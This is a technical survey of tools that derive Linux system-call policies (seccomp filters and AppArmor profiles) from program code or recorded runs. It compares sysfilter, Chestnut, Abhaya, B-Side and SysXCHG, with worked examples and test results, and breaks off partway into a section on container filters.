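# Deriving system-call policies automatically from program code or recorded runs

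## System calls, filters and profiles, and what it means to derive them

A system-call policy lists what a program may ask the operating system to do. While the program runs, the operating system checks each request against the list and refuses any that isn't on it. Such policies are common on Linux. According to *Programmable System Call Security with eBPF* (Jia, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), they apply to every Android app and to containers, which package a program with its files and isolate it from other programs on the same machine.

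Writing a good system-call list by hand is hard because the writer has to know every path that execution can take through the program and its libraries. Tools therefore derive the list by analysing the program's code or by recording what the program does in trial runs. Here, a derived policy means one that a tool produced in either of these ways, rather than one that a person wrote from a description of the program's purpose.

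### System calls

A system call is a program's request to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to do something such as open a file, send data or start another program. A running program can calculate and move data within its own memory by itself, but it needs the kernel for nearly everything else, because the kernel controls the disks, the network and the other processes. The Linux manual page *syscalls(2)* lists several hundred system calls, including `read`, `openat` and `reboot`, and each is identified by a number. To make a call, the program puts the arguments into processor registers and hands control to the kernel, which does the work or returns an error.

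Programmers usually call functions in the C library, which make the system calls for them, and the names of the functions and the calls do not always match. In glibc, the usual C library on Linux, the function `fork` makes the call `clone`, and since version 2.26 the function `open` has made the call `openat`. A program's source code is therefore not enough to list its system calls, and the list can change when only the library has changed.

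Provos (2003) introduced the policy tool Systrace in *Improving Host Security with System Call Policies*. The paper starts from the observation that a program can make persistent changes to a machine only through system calls. Even a program that changes a file by mapping it into its own memory needs a system call to set up the mapping. This makes system calls a convenient place for a check. The check works for programs in any language, and it still applies when an attacker takes over a program and runs their own code inside it.

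### Seccomp filters

Linux can restrict a process's system calls through seccomp, short for "secure computing". Its original mode allowed a process only four calls (`read`, `write`, `_exit` and `sigreturn`), enough for computation but little else. Since Linux 3.5, a process can instead install a filter, which is a small program in a restricted language called BPF. The kernel runs the filter on each system call the process makes.

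According to the Linux manual page *seccomp(2)*, a filter receives the number of the call, a code for the processor architecture, the address of the instruction that made the call, and the raw values of up to six arguments. It uses these to choose an action, which can be to allow the call, allow and log it, make it fail with an error code, or kill the process.

A filter sees only the raw values of a system call's arguments, which seriously restricts what it can check. It can compare a numeric argument, such as the kind of network socket to create, with a rule. But a program passes a file name as a pointer, the address in memory where the name begins, and a filter cannot follow pointers. It can allow or refuse `openat`, but it cannot base that decision on which file the program wants to open. *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, in the Linux kernel documentation, gives the reason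 for this design. If a filter did read the name, another thread of the program could change it between the check and the kernel's use of it.

A filter also keeps no record of earlier calls, and Jia and colleagues show how this can make a policy too permissive. The software that starts a container installs the filter, gives up its own privileges, and then uses an `exec` call to start the program inside. The right policy would allow `exec` only once, but a filter can't enforce that without a record of earlier calls. As a result, `exec` commonly stays allowed for the life of the container, whether or not the program inside needs it.

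Child processes inherit the filter, and it stays in force when a process replaces itself with a different program through `execve`. A process can add more filters if the existing ones allow the call that installs them. The kernel then runs every filter on each system call and applies the most restrictive result, so added filters can only tighten the policy. A process cannot remove a filter. A derived filter must therefore include the calls needed by any other programs that the program starts, and it must allow from the beginning even those calls that the program needs only late in its run.

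Before installing a filter, a process without administrator rights must set the `no_new_privs` flag, which stops it from gaining privileges by starting other programs. Otherwise, a user could write a filter that blocks the call for dropping administrator rights but reports success, then start a privileged program under it. The program would continue as if it had dropped those rights while still holding them.

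### AppArmor profiles

AppArmor puts its checks deeper in the kernel, at the places where the kernel is about to open a file or create a socket. By then the kernel has worked out which path the program means, and a policy can refer to it. An AppArmor profile is such a policy for one program. Here is one for `thumbd`, an invented program that serves small previews of photographs over the web:

```
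profile thumbd /usr/bin/thumbd {
  /srv/photos/**               r,
  /srv/thumbs/*                rw,
  capability net_bind_service,
  network inet tcp,
  /usr/bin/tiffconv            ix,
}
```

The first rule lets `thumbd` read any file at any depth below the photo directory. The next lets it read and write the previews, and write permission in AppArmor includes creating and deleting files. Linux divides the administrator's power into capabilities, and the one listed here lets a program listen on a low-numbered port such as port 80, the standard port for the web. The network rule allows TCP connections over IPv4. The last line lets `thumbd` start a converter (also invented) for photographs in the older TIFF format. A working profile would need more entries, including some for shared libraries.

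The letters `ix` mean that the converter runs under the same profile as `thumbd`. AppArmor's *Rules basics* lists the alternatives: `px` moves the new process to a separate profile, `cx` moves it to a child profile inside the current one, and `ux` runs it unconfined. Starting a program can therefore give a process more permissions under AppArmor, but never under seccomp. The two mechanisms interact through `no_new_privs`. Once a process has set that flag, AppArmor lets it move only to a profile that provably grants no more than its present one.

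In enforce mode, AppArmor blocks and logs any operation that matches no rule. According to the AppArmor manual page, the kernel in complain mode logs operations the profile would have refused but lets them proceed, except for those covered by an explicit `deny` rule and some that fail for other reasons. In either mode, a profile cannot grant anything that ordinary file permissions withhold.

### Two purposes

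People restrict system calls for two reasons, both given in *SysComb* (Rossi, Abbadini and colleagues, 2026). The first is to protect the kernel. Each call runs kernel code that may contain a flaw, and an attacker who exploits a kernel flaw can gain control of the entire machine. Blocking a call prevents the program from using it to reach that code, which is usually called attack surface reduction. The second reason is confinement, which means limiting what a hijacked or misbehaving program can do to files, the network and other programs, even when the kernel has no flaw.

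A policy can reduce the kernel's attack surface well but confine the program badly, or the reverse. A filter that allows only forty calls, among them `openat`, `read`, `socket`, `connect` and `write`, closes off a great deal of kernel code. Yet a hijacked program under this filter can still open every file that its user account may read and send the contents anywhere. The profile for `thumbd` prevents most of that theft by limiting reads to a few directories, but it allows many calls that have nothing to do with files or sockets. According to the kernel documentation, system call filtering "isn't a sandbox", and policy about a program's logical behaviour belongs with other mechanisms. A count of blocked calls is therefore a fair but crude measure of attack surface and a poor measure of confinement.

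The default seccomp filter in Docker, the most familiar software for running containers, shows why people want tighter policies than the defaults. By Docker's count, the filter blocks around 44 of more than 300 system calls. (The figure is approximate; Docker's own table of significant blocked calls has 55 rows, and some of those calls are blocked only with particular arguments.) Most of the blocked calls are for administering a machine, such as mounting file systems, loading kernel modules or setting the clock, and many of them would fail in an ordinary container anyway because it lacks the required capability. Docker calls the filter "moderately protective" and aims for wide compatibility. Because one list has to serve databases, web servers and everything else, a program that uses sixty different calls can still make about two hundred others.

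*BEACON* (Kang, Marin and colleagues, 2025) argues for fitting a policy to each container because of this surplus. A spare call can be dangerous even if it looks harmless. The paper cites a flaw that let attackers escape from a container to the host through `waitid`, a routine call that a program uses to wait for its child processes.

### Deriving a policy, and what can go wrong

A tool can derive a tighter policy from a program's code or from recorded runs. In code analysis, the tool builds a call graph, a map of which functions in the program and its libraries can call which others, and collects every system call reachable from the program's starting point. In recording, someone runs the program and logs what it does, and a tool turns the log into rules. SUSE's *Building profiles from the command line* describes this for AppArmor, with the program in complain mode while its user tries as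 many functions as possible. According to Kang and colleagues, recording usually underestimates what a program needs, because some code never runs during the recording, while code analysis usually overestimates it, because it includes everything that might run.

To be exact about "underestimate" and "overestimate", it helps to keep four sets of operations apart.

- **Observed** behaviour: the operations that the program performed in the recorded runs.
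- **Reachable** behaviour: the operations that the program's own code could perform on some input and in some environment.
- **Intended** behaviour: the operations that the person responsible wants the program to be able to perform.
- **Permitted** behaviour: the operations that the policy allows.

For a given version of a program, the observed set is contained in the reachable set, but the intended set need not contain, or be contained in, either one. Provos defines a good policy as one that allows only the actions the program needs for its intended functionality. In other words, the permitted set should equal the part of the intended set that the program uses.

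A policy can err in two ways. A *false denial* occurs when the policy blocks an operation that the program can reach and legitimately needs. An *excess permission* occurs when it allows an operation that the program's purpose does not require.

Suppose the operator of `thumbd` records it for a week. Nobody uploads a TIFF file that week, so the converter never runs. `thumbd` contacts its maker's server to check for updates every time it starts, which the operator does not know about and would not want. One of its libraries can also send a crash report to the library's developers, but `thumbd` does not crash during the recording. The table is based on the assumptions that the policy language can distinguish all these operations and that the code analysis makes no mistakes.

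| Operation | Observed | Reachable | Intended | Policy from recording | Policy from code analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a photograph | yes | yes | yes | correctly allowed | correctly allowed |
| Start the TIFF converter | no | yes | yes | false denial | correctly allowed |
| Contact the update server | yes | yes | no | excess permission | excess permission |
| Send a crash report | no | yes | no | correctly refused | excess permission |
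| Inspect another process with `ptrace` | no | no | no | correctly refused | correctly refused |

The last row matters because once an attacker hijacks `thumbd` and runs their own code inside it, the reachable set no longer limits which system calls the process can make. Only the permitted set does. Docker's default filter blocks `ptrace` only on kernels older than 4.8, so on a newer kernel `ptrace` would be one more excess permission, which `thumbd` doesn't need but which might help an intruder.

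Real policy languages are coarser than the table assumes, which adds further excess permissions. A seccomp filter derived from the recorded week would allow `connect` because the update check uses it, so it would also allow the crash report. Even the handwritten profile above permits both, since `network inet tcp` covers connections in either direction and to any address. Recent versions of AppArmor can restrict a network rule to particular addresses and ports if the kernel supports it.

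The two errors are also discovered in different ways. A false denial makes something fail, though perhaps not soon. The seccomp manual page warns that testing can miss such bugs when they lie in rarely used code. A recorded run can miss even ordinary code. In tests by Kang and colleagues, the Redis database made calls such as `fsync`, which forces data onto the disk, only once clients were reading and writing data, so a policy recorded from an idle server would break it on its first day of normal use. An excess permission causes no failure, so the operator may learn of it only from an attack.

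Docker's default filter, which was not derived from any one program, showed both errors within a few weeks in 2026. On 29 April, researchers disclosed "Copy Fail", a flaw in the part of the Linux kernel that provides cryptography to programs through AF_ALG sockets. *Mitigating CVE-2026-31431 ("Copy Fail") in Docker Engine* (Docker, 2026) reports that the default filter had allowed containers to create these sockets, which was all an attacker needed to tamper with the host's cached copies of files. Any container that did not need AF_ALG therefore had an excess permission.

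Docker's engineers changed the filter to refuse AF_ALG in the `socket` call, where the socket type is a plain number that a filter can check. But an older call, `socketcall`, can create the same sockets and passes its arguments behind a pointer, where a filter can't read them. Docker blocked that call completely, which caused false denials on a large scale by breaking networking for many 32-bit programs. The next release allowed `socketcall` again and added a rule against AF_ALG to the default AppArmor profile instead. AppArmor checks at the point where the kernel creates the socket, so the rule applies whichever call the program used. Docker shipped an equivalent rule for SELinux, another Linux security module. On a host that runs neither module, Docker's defaults still allowed programs to create AF_ALG sockets through `socketcall`. The proper fix was a kernel update. For users who could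 not update at once, Docker suggested stopping the kernel from loading its AF_ALG code, which works only if that code is a loadable module.

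## Extracting the system calls a program can make from its code

A filter fitted to one program requires a list of the system calls the program can make, and this information is scattered through the compiled code. On 64-bit Intel and AMD machines (x86-64), a program makes a system call with the instruction `syscall`, and the number in the register `rax` selects the call. Collecting the numbers for every `syscall` instruction in the program and its libraries would produce a filter that allows almost everything, because the C library contains code for almost every Linux system call. Most of the effort therefore goes into working out which functions the program can reach.

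*sysfilter* (DeMarinis, Williams-King and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool that does this without source code. It takes a program file installed on a Linux machine and produces a seccomp filter for it.

### Finding the functions that can run

sysfilter first collects the code that the program loads when it starts. A Linux program file names the shared libraries it needs, and each library names its own, so sysfilter follows the names until no new ones turn up. It also includes the dynamic loader, the system software that brings the libraries into memory. Some programs choose further libraries while they are running. The files don't list these, so the user has to supply them.

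The next step is disassembly, which turns the bytes of the files back into instructions. No method can do this perfectly for every program, because data can be mixed in with the instructions and the boundaries between functions may be unmarked. DeMarinis and colleagues rely on how two common compilers, GCC and LLVM, generate files. Both keep code and data separate, and both add tables for unwinding the stack when an error occurs, which also record where each function begins and ends.

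sysfilter can then build the call graph. It begins with the functions that run in any case: the program's entry point, and the set-up and clean-up functions of the program and its libraries. It scans each one for direct calls, in which the instruction itself gives the function to call. It adds those functions, scans them in turn, and continues until it finds no more. For calls from one library into another, it repeats the name lookup that the loader would do. The result is the *direct call graph*.

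Many calls are indirect, however. A C program can store a function's address in a variable and later call whatever function the variable points to, and C++ programs do much the same with virtual methods. The machine instruction then gives only the register or memory location that holds the address. Working out exactly which addresses could be there is undecidable in general, so no algorithm gets it right for every program. A tool therefore has to err toward including too few functions or too many. Leaving out a function that the program does call risks a false denial, so a tool meant to avoid false denials has to over-approximate and accept some excess permissions.

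sysfilter's way of doing so rests on a simple observation. A program cannot call a function through a pointer unless some code or data first supplied the function's address (programmers call this "taking" the address). The address-taken functions therefore include every possible target of every indirect call. To find them, sysfilter requires position-independent code, which can run wherever the loader puts it in memory. Files of this kind carry relocation entries, notes that tell the loader which stored addresses to adjust, and sysfilter picks out the entries that refer to the start of a function. It then adds all those functions and everything they reach through direct calls. If *D* is the set of functions in the direct call graph, *A* is the set of address-taken functions and their callees, and *F* is the set that can really run, then *F* ⊆ *D* ∪ *A*.

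This union is safe but too large, since each address-taken function adds its own callees, whether or not the program ever uses the pointer. sysfilter therefore drops an address-taken function if only functions outside the call graph take its address. Each removal can make other functions removable, so it repeats the check until nothing changes. Addresses stored in data, such as a table of functions, are harder to handle because sysfilter needs the table's start and end to check whether any reachable function uses it. It gets these from the file's symbols, a list of names and positions left by the compiler. Some distributors strip the symbols to save space, and sysfilter then keeps every function in the table.

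DeMarinis and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a toy program of eleven functions:

- `main` calls `f1`, stores the address that `f1` returns, and calls the function at that address.
- `f1` returns the address of `f3`.
- `f2` returns the address of `f4`, but nothing calls `f2`.
- `f4` calls `f5`, which calls a function from a table. The table holds the addresses of `f6` and `f7`.
- `f7` calls `f8`.
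- `f9` runs automatically before `main` and calls `f10`.

| Stage | Functions in the set |
|---|---|
| Direct call graph (*D*) | `main`, `f1`, `f9`, `f10` |
| Address-taken functions and their callees (*A*) | `f3`, `f4`, `f5`, `f6`, `f7`, `f8` |
| Union of the two | everything except `f2` |
| After pruning, without symbols | `main`, `f1`, `f3`, `f6`, `f7`, `f8`, `f9`, `f10` |
| After pruning, with symbols | `main`, `f1`, `f3`, `f9`, `f10` |

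Only `f2` takes the address of `f4`, and `f2` never runs, so sysfilter removes `f4` and then `f5`, which only `f4` calls. With symbols, sysfilter can also determine that only `f5` used the table, so it removes `f6` and `f7`, and then `f8`. The five remaining functions are exactly the ones that can run.

The three extra functions in the stripped version could make its filter much more permissive. If `f8` contained the program's only `execve`, the stripped file's filter would allow the program to start other programs, unlike the filter for the version with symbols.

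### From functions to a filter

sysfilter now looks for `syscall` instructions in the functions that survived. At each one it traces `rax` backwards through the function to the instructions that set it. Usually the compiler has put a constant there just beforehand, as in `mov $0x3,%eax`, which selects call 3, `close`.

The C library also offers a general-purpose function, `syscall()`, which takes the call number as its first argument. To find that number, sysfilter traces the register `rdi`, which holds the first argument, in the functions that call `syscall()`. If a program loads a call number from memory or takes the address of `syscall()`, sysfilter stops. The user can choose to get a warning instead and accept a list that may be incomplete.

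The last step turns the numbers into a seccomp filter. The sample filter in the paper works like this:

```
if the architecture is not x86-64:            kill the process
if the number lies outside the normal range:  kill the process
if the number is 0, 1, 15 or 60:              allow the call
otherwise:                                    kill the process
```

The four numbers stand for `read`, `write`, `rt_sigreturn` and `exit`, the same four calls that seccomp allowed in its original mode. The paper swaps the names of `rt_sigreturn` and `exit`.

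The filter has to check the architecture because the same number can refer to different system calls on different architectures. Number 102 is `getuid` for 64-bit programs but `socketcall`, an old networking call, for 32-bit ones. An intruder in a 64-bit process can often make 32-bit calls through an older instruction, so without the check, a filter that allowed `getuid` would also give the intruder access to the network.

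sysfilter puts the finished filter into a small library and edits the program file so that the loader installs it at start-up. The filter checks only call numbers, not arguments. If a program starts other programs, sysfilter can merge their lists.

### How sysfilter did in tests

DeMarinis and colleagues derived filters for 411 program files from ten software projects, including the web server Nginx, the database MariaDB and the video tool FFmpeg. With the filters in force, they ran about 38,500 tests from the projects' own test suites, and all of them passed. The small database SQLite supplied 31,190 of those tests, so the evidence is less broad than the total makes it look. They also left out tests that run arbitrary external programs, such as the Perl scripts in Nginx's suite. Still, Nginx passed 356 tests and MariaDB 2,059, which is decent evidence that the filters allow the system calls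 the programs need for ordinary work.

A filter that allowed every call would also have passed, so the number of calls each filter allows matters. The filter for Nginx allowed 128 of the 347 calls that Linux offered at the time. The filter for the download tool Wget allowed 107, and the one for the macro processor M4 allowed 70.

The researchers ran the extraction step on 33,829 programs in the Debian distribution and succeeded with 30,398, or about 90%. The median program had 90 calls on its list, and the largest had 215. All but one had at least 40. Even `/bin/false`, which only reports failure, had 40, because the start-up code that loads shared libraries can reach that many. Half of the programs took under about 30 seconds to analyse, and nine in ten took under 200 seconds.

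To measure how well such filters protect the kernel, the researchers also counted the Debian programs whose lists contained the calls involved in each of 23 known kernel flaws. About 0.4% of programs could still reach the faulty code for two flaws in `ptrace`, compared with 64% for a flaw involving `clone` and `unshare`. A tailored filter therefore protects well against flaws in rare calls but much less well against flaws in common ones. It is even less effective at confining an intruder, because 55% of the programs had `execve` or its variant `execveat` on their lists. An intruder in any of those could start another program, though only under the same filter.

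The filters cost little speed. Nginx lost at most 6% of its throughput when the kernel compiled the filter to machine code.

### Where the analysis gives up

Plugins are the most common difficulty. A program can load a library by name at run time with `dlopen`, as web servers and media players often do. In the Debian study, sysfilter could work out only about 37% of the names that programs passed to `dlopen`. For the rest, someone who knows the program has to list the plugins.

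When the C library looks up users and host names, it loads other libraries according to a configuration file, `nsswitch.conf`. These libraries consult local files, the internet's name servers or a company directory. sysfilter reads the file and includes the matching libraries in its analysis. The resulting filter therefore fits the machine's settings at the time of the analysis, and an administrator who later changes them may have to derive the filter again.

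Tracing `rax` fails when the program reads the call number from memory. In the Debian study, this ruled out QEMU, which emulates other computers, and stress-ng, which puts a machine under load. Both contain code that makes whatever call another part of the program selects. A tool could produce a safe list for them only by allowing nearly every call.

Some programs also write new machine code into memory as they run. Browsers do this to speed up scripts on web pages. This code isn't in any file at the time of the analysis, so reading the files can't reveal its system calls. For this reason, sysfilter is not meant for interpreters and similar environments.

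### Other designs and what they need

Three other tools change different parts of this procedure. *Automating Seccomp Filter Generation for Linux Applications* (Canella, Werner and colleagues, 2020) presents Chestnut, which has one analyser for source code and another for program files. *Automated Policy Synthesis for System Call Sandboxing* (Pailoor, Wang and colleagues, 2020) presents Abhaya, which produces rules about arguments as well as call numbers. *B-Side* (Thévenon, Nguetchouang and colleagues, 2024) analyses program files, as sysfilter does, but searches them more thoroughly for call numbers.

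| Tool | What it needs | Possible targets of an indirect call |
|---|---|---|
| sysfilter | Position-independent program file with unwinding tables | Any address-taken function left after pruning |
| Chestnut, compiler version | C source code that LLVM can compile | Any address-taken function of the matching type |
| Chestnut, binary version | Program file | Targets found by angr, an existing analysis toolkit |
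| Abhaya | C or C++ source code that LLVM can compile | Targets found by a separate pointer analysis |
| B-Side | Program file, not deliberately obscured | Any function whose address reachable code loads |

### Chestnut

The compiler knows each function's type, meaning the kinds of argument it takes and the kind of result it returns. Chestnut's compiler version uses this to narrow down the possible targets of indirect calls. If a program calls through a pointer to a function that takes one integer and returns nothing, Chestnut counts only functions of that type as possible targets. Canella and colleagues found that this added 7.9 seconds to the build of Nginx, while an earlier tool that tracked pointers more carefully had increased the build time from one minute to 83. But the C library's `read` and `write` functions have the same type, so if a program may call one of them through a pointer,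 the policy allows both. The method is also safe only for correctly typed programs, because C lets a programmer convert a pointer from one function type to another, and Chestnut could then miss the true target.

The binary version starts at each `syscall` instruction and searches backwards through up to 30 instructions for the system-call number. It then uses angr to find which library functions lead to that instruction.

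Across 18 applications, Chestnut blocked an average of 302 of Linux's 349 system calls with its compiler version and 288 with its binary version. Ten of the 18 are tiny utilities such as `true` and `pwd`, which raise the averages. Under the compiler version, the eight larger programs could still make between 61 and 105 calls. Nginx could make 105, of which its tests used 48.

The binary version blocked `execve` and `execveat` in 14 of the 18 applications, compared with nine for the compiler version. Only the binary version blocked them in `env`. Canella and colleagues say they checked by hand that `env` doesn't need these calls. That is hard to accept, because people usually run `env` to start another program with altered settings, which requires `execve`. The compiler version's looser filter for `env` looks correct.

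Chestnut has an optional second phase that runs the program, records its calls, and adds any that the analysis missed to the derived list. For SQLite, this added 13 calls to the binary version's list, each of which would otherwise have been a false denial. Canella and colleagues attribute such gaps to rare cases that their prototype doesn't handle. `git diff` and `git log` also needed this phase because they start a separate program to display their output. That program inherits git's filter but needs calls that git doesn't.

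The user can also have the second phase remove calls that never occurred in the recording. This makes the filter tighter but gives up the main advantage of code analysis, which is covering code that never ran. In the team's measurements, FFmpeg's test suite ran only 59% of the program's lines.

The team also ran a public website for six months on a copy of Nginx built with the compiler version. It served about 100,000 requests, and the filter refused no calls. (The paper's text gives 105 as the number of calls blocked, but its results table gives 105 as the number allowed.) Continuous trials on live servers are unusual in this literature, so this one is useful, but it was not very demanding. The site received about 550 requests a day, and the filter allowed twice as many calls as Nginx had used in its tests.

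The Chestnut paper also tested sysfilter on three statically linked programs, which contain their libraries in a single file and did not meet sysfilter's requirement of position-independent code. For the Redis server, sysfilter's default mode listed only 12 calls, although Redis had used 35 in tests, because the pruning step had removed `main` and with it the whole application. Failing on an unsupported program is reasonable, but sysfilter should have reported an error instead of returning an incomplete list that would have broken the server if enforced.

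### Abhaya

A list of call numbers can't distinguish a program that only reads files from one that also writes them, since both use `open`. Abhaya also tries to infer the calls' arguments. In an example from Pailoor and colleagues, a short program opens a file with `fopen(infile, "re")` and prints it. Abhaya traces `re` into the C library, where `r` becomes 0 (read only) and `e` becomes `0x10000` (close the file if the process starts another program). It infers that the second argument of `open` is always `0x10000`, so the program never opens a file for writing.

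Abhaya then has to express the calls and arguments found by its analysis in the policy language of a particular operating system. OpenBSD's mechanism, pledge, offers 35 predefined groups of permissions, such as `rpath` for reading files and `wpath` for writing them. If the formula Φ describes what the analysis found, an acceptable policy ψ must satisfy Φ ⇒ ψ, meaning that the policy allows everything the program may do. An acceptable policy is optimal if no other acceptable policy allows strictly less. The 35 groups can be combined into about 34 billion policies, but Abhaya needed to consider only 64 of them to choose `rpath` and `stdio`, the group for basic input and output.

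Seccomp has no such groups, so Abhaya has to generate conditions on the arguments, which it does by trial and error. Suppose the analysis shows that an argument lies between 50 and 52, and Abhaya needs a rule of the form "less than *c*". It might first try *c* = 0, which fails because 52 is a legitimate value, so it then considers only values of *c* above 52. Next it might try 55, which works, and it rules out all larger values. Then it finds 53, and a solver for logical formulas confirms that no smaller value works.

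Pailoor and colleagues call their policies sound, meaning that the policies never stop a legitimate execution. They count an execution as legitimate only if it involves no undefined behaviour, the C standard's term for errors such as writing past the end of an array. This exclusion makes sense because many attacks begin with such errors, and a policy that covered what could happen afterwards would have to allow any system call. But plenty of working programs contain undefined behaviour that does no visible harm, and the guarantee doesn't cover them. The proof also applies to the method rather than the finished tool. It uses a simplified programming language and assumes a pointer analysis that is always correct, so the tool could still block a legitimate execution.

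The team tested Abhaya on 674 programs, 491 for Linux and 183 for OpenBSD, at an average of 8.7 minutes each. The Linux filters blocked all 23 published kernel attacks the team had collected. Published attacks often include calls they don't need, so the team then reduced each one to its essential calls. For about 90% of the programs, the filters still blocked all 23. That share fell to 13% when the team turned off argument tracking, which is the best evidence in these studies that call numbers alone make a coarse policy.

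On OpenBSD, the researchers compared Abhaya's policies with ones the developers had written by hand. The two were identical for 63% of the programs. For about 8%, Abhaya found no sound policy. Those programs take the first argument of `socket` from a data structure the analysis couldn't follow, so Abhaya had to assume the argument could have any value, but every pledge group restricts it.

Some of the differences were mistakes in the handwritten policies. The policy for `csplit`, which splits files, lacked a group that the program needs when it creates a temporary file, so OpenBSD would have killed the program in legitimate use. The seccomp filter in `sshd`, the standard program for remote logins, allowed a call that `sshd` didn't need and lacked `writev`, which it needs when built with musl, a small alternative to the usual C library. The developers confirmed these errors.

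### B-Side, and why the three averages differ

Many languages and libraries have their own version of the C library's `syscall()`, a wrapper function that receives a system-call number from its caller and makes the call. Go programs pass the number through memory. A tool that examines only the function containing the `syscall` instruction can't find a number set elsewhere. According to Thévenon and colleagues, sysfilter misses calls for this reason, and Chestnut recognises the wrapper in the usual C library but not those of Go or musl.

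B-Side uses symbolic execution, which runs code with placeholders for unknown values. It works backwards from a `syscall` instruction one block of code at a time, and from each block it runs forwards to see whether `rax` gets a definite value. If it does, B-Side records the number and stops searching back along that path. To recognise wrappers, B-Side checks whether anything between the start of the function and the `syscall` instruction determines the value. If nothing does, it continues the search in the function's callers. The method handles numbers that pass through memory, but it is slow: analysing Redis took 25 minutes and almost 12 gigabytes of memory.

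Thévenon and colleagues compared the three tools on six widely used server and database programs, including Nginx, Redis and SQLite. As ground truth, they used the calls that each program made during its full test suite. B-Side missed none of these calls, while sysfilter and Chestnut both missed some. This seems to conflict with the perfect test results that DeMarinis and colleagues reported for sysfilter on Nginx, Redis and SQLite. Both findings may be right, since the two studies used different versions of the programs and libraries, but sysfilter's lists can't be assumed to be complete for every build.

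The researchers summarized accuracy with the F1 score. Precision *P* is the share of listed calls that appear in the recording, recall *R* is the share of recorded calls that appear on the list, and F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). B-Side averaged 0.81, sysfilter 0.53 and Chestnut 0.31. With no missed calls, a score of 0.81 means a precision of about 0.68, so roughly a third of the calls that B-Side listed never occurred in the tests. The programs may make some of those calls in situations the tests didn't cover, but the score still counts them as errors. It also gives a false denial no more weight than an excess permission.

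The headline comparison covers 557 Debian programs, for which B-Side listed an average of 43 calls, Chestnut 271 and sysfilter 95. Each average includes only the programs that the tool in question managed to analyse:

| | B-Side | Chestnut | sysfilter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs analysed, of 557 | 441 | 310 | 109 |
| Average calls | 43 | 271 | 95 |
| Statically linked programs analysed, of 231 | 227 | 4 | 1 |
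| Average calls | 32 | 28 | 24 |
| Dynamically linked programs analysed, of 326 | 214 | 306 | 108 |
| Average calls | 55 | 274 | 96 |

More than half of the programs B-Side analysed successfully were statically linked. These had short system-call lists, and the other two tools could hardly analyse them. Including them lowers B-Side's average from 55 to 43. B-Side also failed on 112 dynamically linked programs because the analysis exceeded a three-hour limit. If those tended to be large and complicated, as seems likely, its average of 55 is also too low. A fair comparison would cover only programs that all three tools could handle, but it can't be made from the published averages.

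The selection was also unusual because the researchers took only programs that contain their own `syscall` instruction, whereas most Linux programs make system calls through the C library. The selected programs are more likely to have the wrappers that B-Side was built to handle. The sysfilter tool succeeded with only 20% of them, compared with 90% in its own Debian study.

Part of the gap is nevertheless real. On the six server and database programs, where all three tools analysed the same code, B-Side always listed fewer than 100 calls, sysfilter more than 103 and Chestnut more than 268. Thévenon and colleagues attribute Chestnut's long lists to its short backward search and its poor handling of wrappers. But when Canella and colleagues ran the same analyser on Nginx, they got 106 calls. That disagreement is too large for 271 to be a reliable figure for Chestnut in general.

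B-Side's short lists may leave out system calls that a program can make. Thévenon and colleagues write that the tool finds the possible targets of indirect calls by looking for instructions that load a function's address. In the toy program above, the addresses of `f6` and `f7` appear only in a table, and no instruction loads them individually. If `f5` were reachable, this kind of search could miss both functions and any system calls inside them. DeMarinis and colleagues had criticised an earlier study for ignoring such tables. The six test suites revealed no missed calls, but Thévenon and colleagues do not claim that B-Side finds every call, and they say that no existing tool can guarantee this from program files alone.

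## Narrowing a filter to a container, a configuration or a phase of execution

A filter derived from a program's code allows every system call the program might make, with any settings and at any time between start and exit. Tools can shorten this list by taking into account which programs run together, how the administrator has configured them, or how far execution has progressed. Doing so has drawbacks, such as requiring source code or a modified kernel, or producing a filter that fits only one set of options.

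### Programs that start other programs

On Linux, a program usually starts another by copying its own process with `clone` and then loading the new program into the copy with `execve`. The seccomp filter stays in force through both steps, so the new program runs under a filter meant for the old one.

The invented preview server `thumbd` starts a TIFF converter, `tiffconv`. In this example, both programs need a common core of calls, such as `read`, `write` and `seccomp`, which installs a filter. `thumbd` also needs `accept4` to take connections from browsers, and `clone` and `execve` to start `tiffconv`. `tiffconv` also needs `ftruncate` to set the length of its output file. Under a filter for `thumbd` alone, `tiffconv` starts normally, but the kernel kills it when it calls `ftruncate`. This false denial would happen even if the lists for both programs were perfect.

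Because a process can't loosen its filter later, the only remedy within seccomp is to allow `ftruncate` from the beginning. DeMarinis and colleagues built two ways of doing this into sysfilter. In union mode, both programs get the combined list. In hierarchical mode, `thumbd` gets the combined list, but when the process switches to running the converter, it loses the calls the converter doesn't need. SysXCHG instead changes the kernel so that each program gets exactly its own list.

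| Method | Calls `thumbd` may make, beyond the core | Calls `tiffconv` may make, beyond the core |
|---|---|---|
| Filter for `thumbd` alone | `accept4`, `clone`, `execve` | the same three, so it fails |
| Union mode | all four | all four |
| Hierarchical mode | all four | `ftruncate` |
| SysXCHG | `accept4`, `clone`, `execve` | `ftruncate` |

In hierarchical mode, DeMarinis and colleagues reduce the list of allowed system calls right before `execve`. But the reduced list in their example leaves out `execve`, so a filter installed then would stop the second program from starting. The reduction has to wait until the new program has loaded.

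The combined list can be much longer than a program's own. Gaidis, Atlidakis and Kemerlis measured this in *SysXCHG* (2023) on shell scripts, which do much of their work by starting other programs. By sysfilter's analysis, the shell `bash` needs 84 calls itself, but it had to be allowed 173 to run a script that processes audio files. The utility `xargs`, which runs a command on a list of inputs, needs 51 calls itself but had to be allowed 109 in a script that analysed weather data.

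SysXCHG stores each program's filter inside the program file. When a process calls `execve`, the modified kernel replaces the old program's filter with the new program's. Filters that a program installs from its own code still work as before and stay in force.

Exchanging filters gives up the guarantee that permissions only shrink. A hijacked program could write a new program file that has no filter, start it and so make any system call. SysXCHG therefore relies on digital signatures, which the kernel checks before it starts a program. In the prototype, the kernel checks only files that belong to one designated user group. This seems to leave a gap, since an attacker might create the file under a different group, though Gaidis and colleagues write that it does not weaken the protection. Signatures also don't prevent a hijacked `thumbd` from starting a genuine program that is allowed more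 calls, such as a shell. Under ordinary seccomp, that shell would be limited to the calls allowed for `thumbd`.

The kernel changes come to about 600 lines, and each program needs a new signature after an update. The exchange added little to the running time, at most 2.74% on the larger scripts and 7.81% on one-line scripts that finish within milliseconds. A faster type of filter, which gives each process its own copy of the kernel's table of system calls, reduced these maximums to 1.71% and 3.30%. Gaidis and colleagues report that the exchange removes all the excess that inheritance causes. However, the lists still come from sysfilter and contain whatever excess its analysis leaves in.

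### One filter for a container

Most containers exist to run one program, but they start several others first. Docker's MongoDB image, for example, runs `bash`, `chown`, `find`, `id` and `numactl` to prepare the environment for the database. Docker installs its filter when it launches the container, so the filter has to allow every system call that any of these programs needs.

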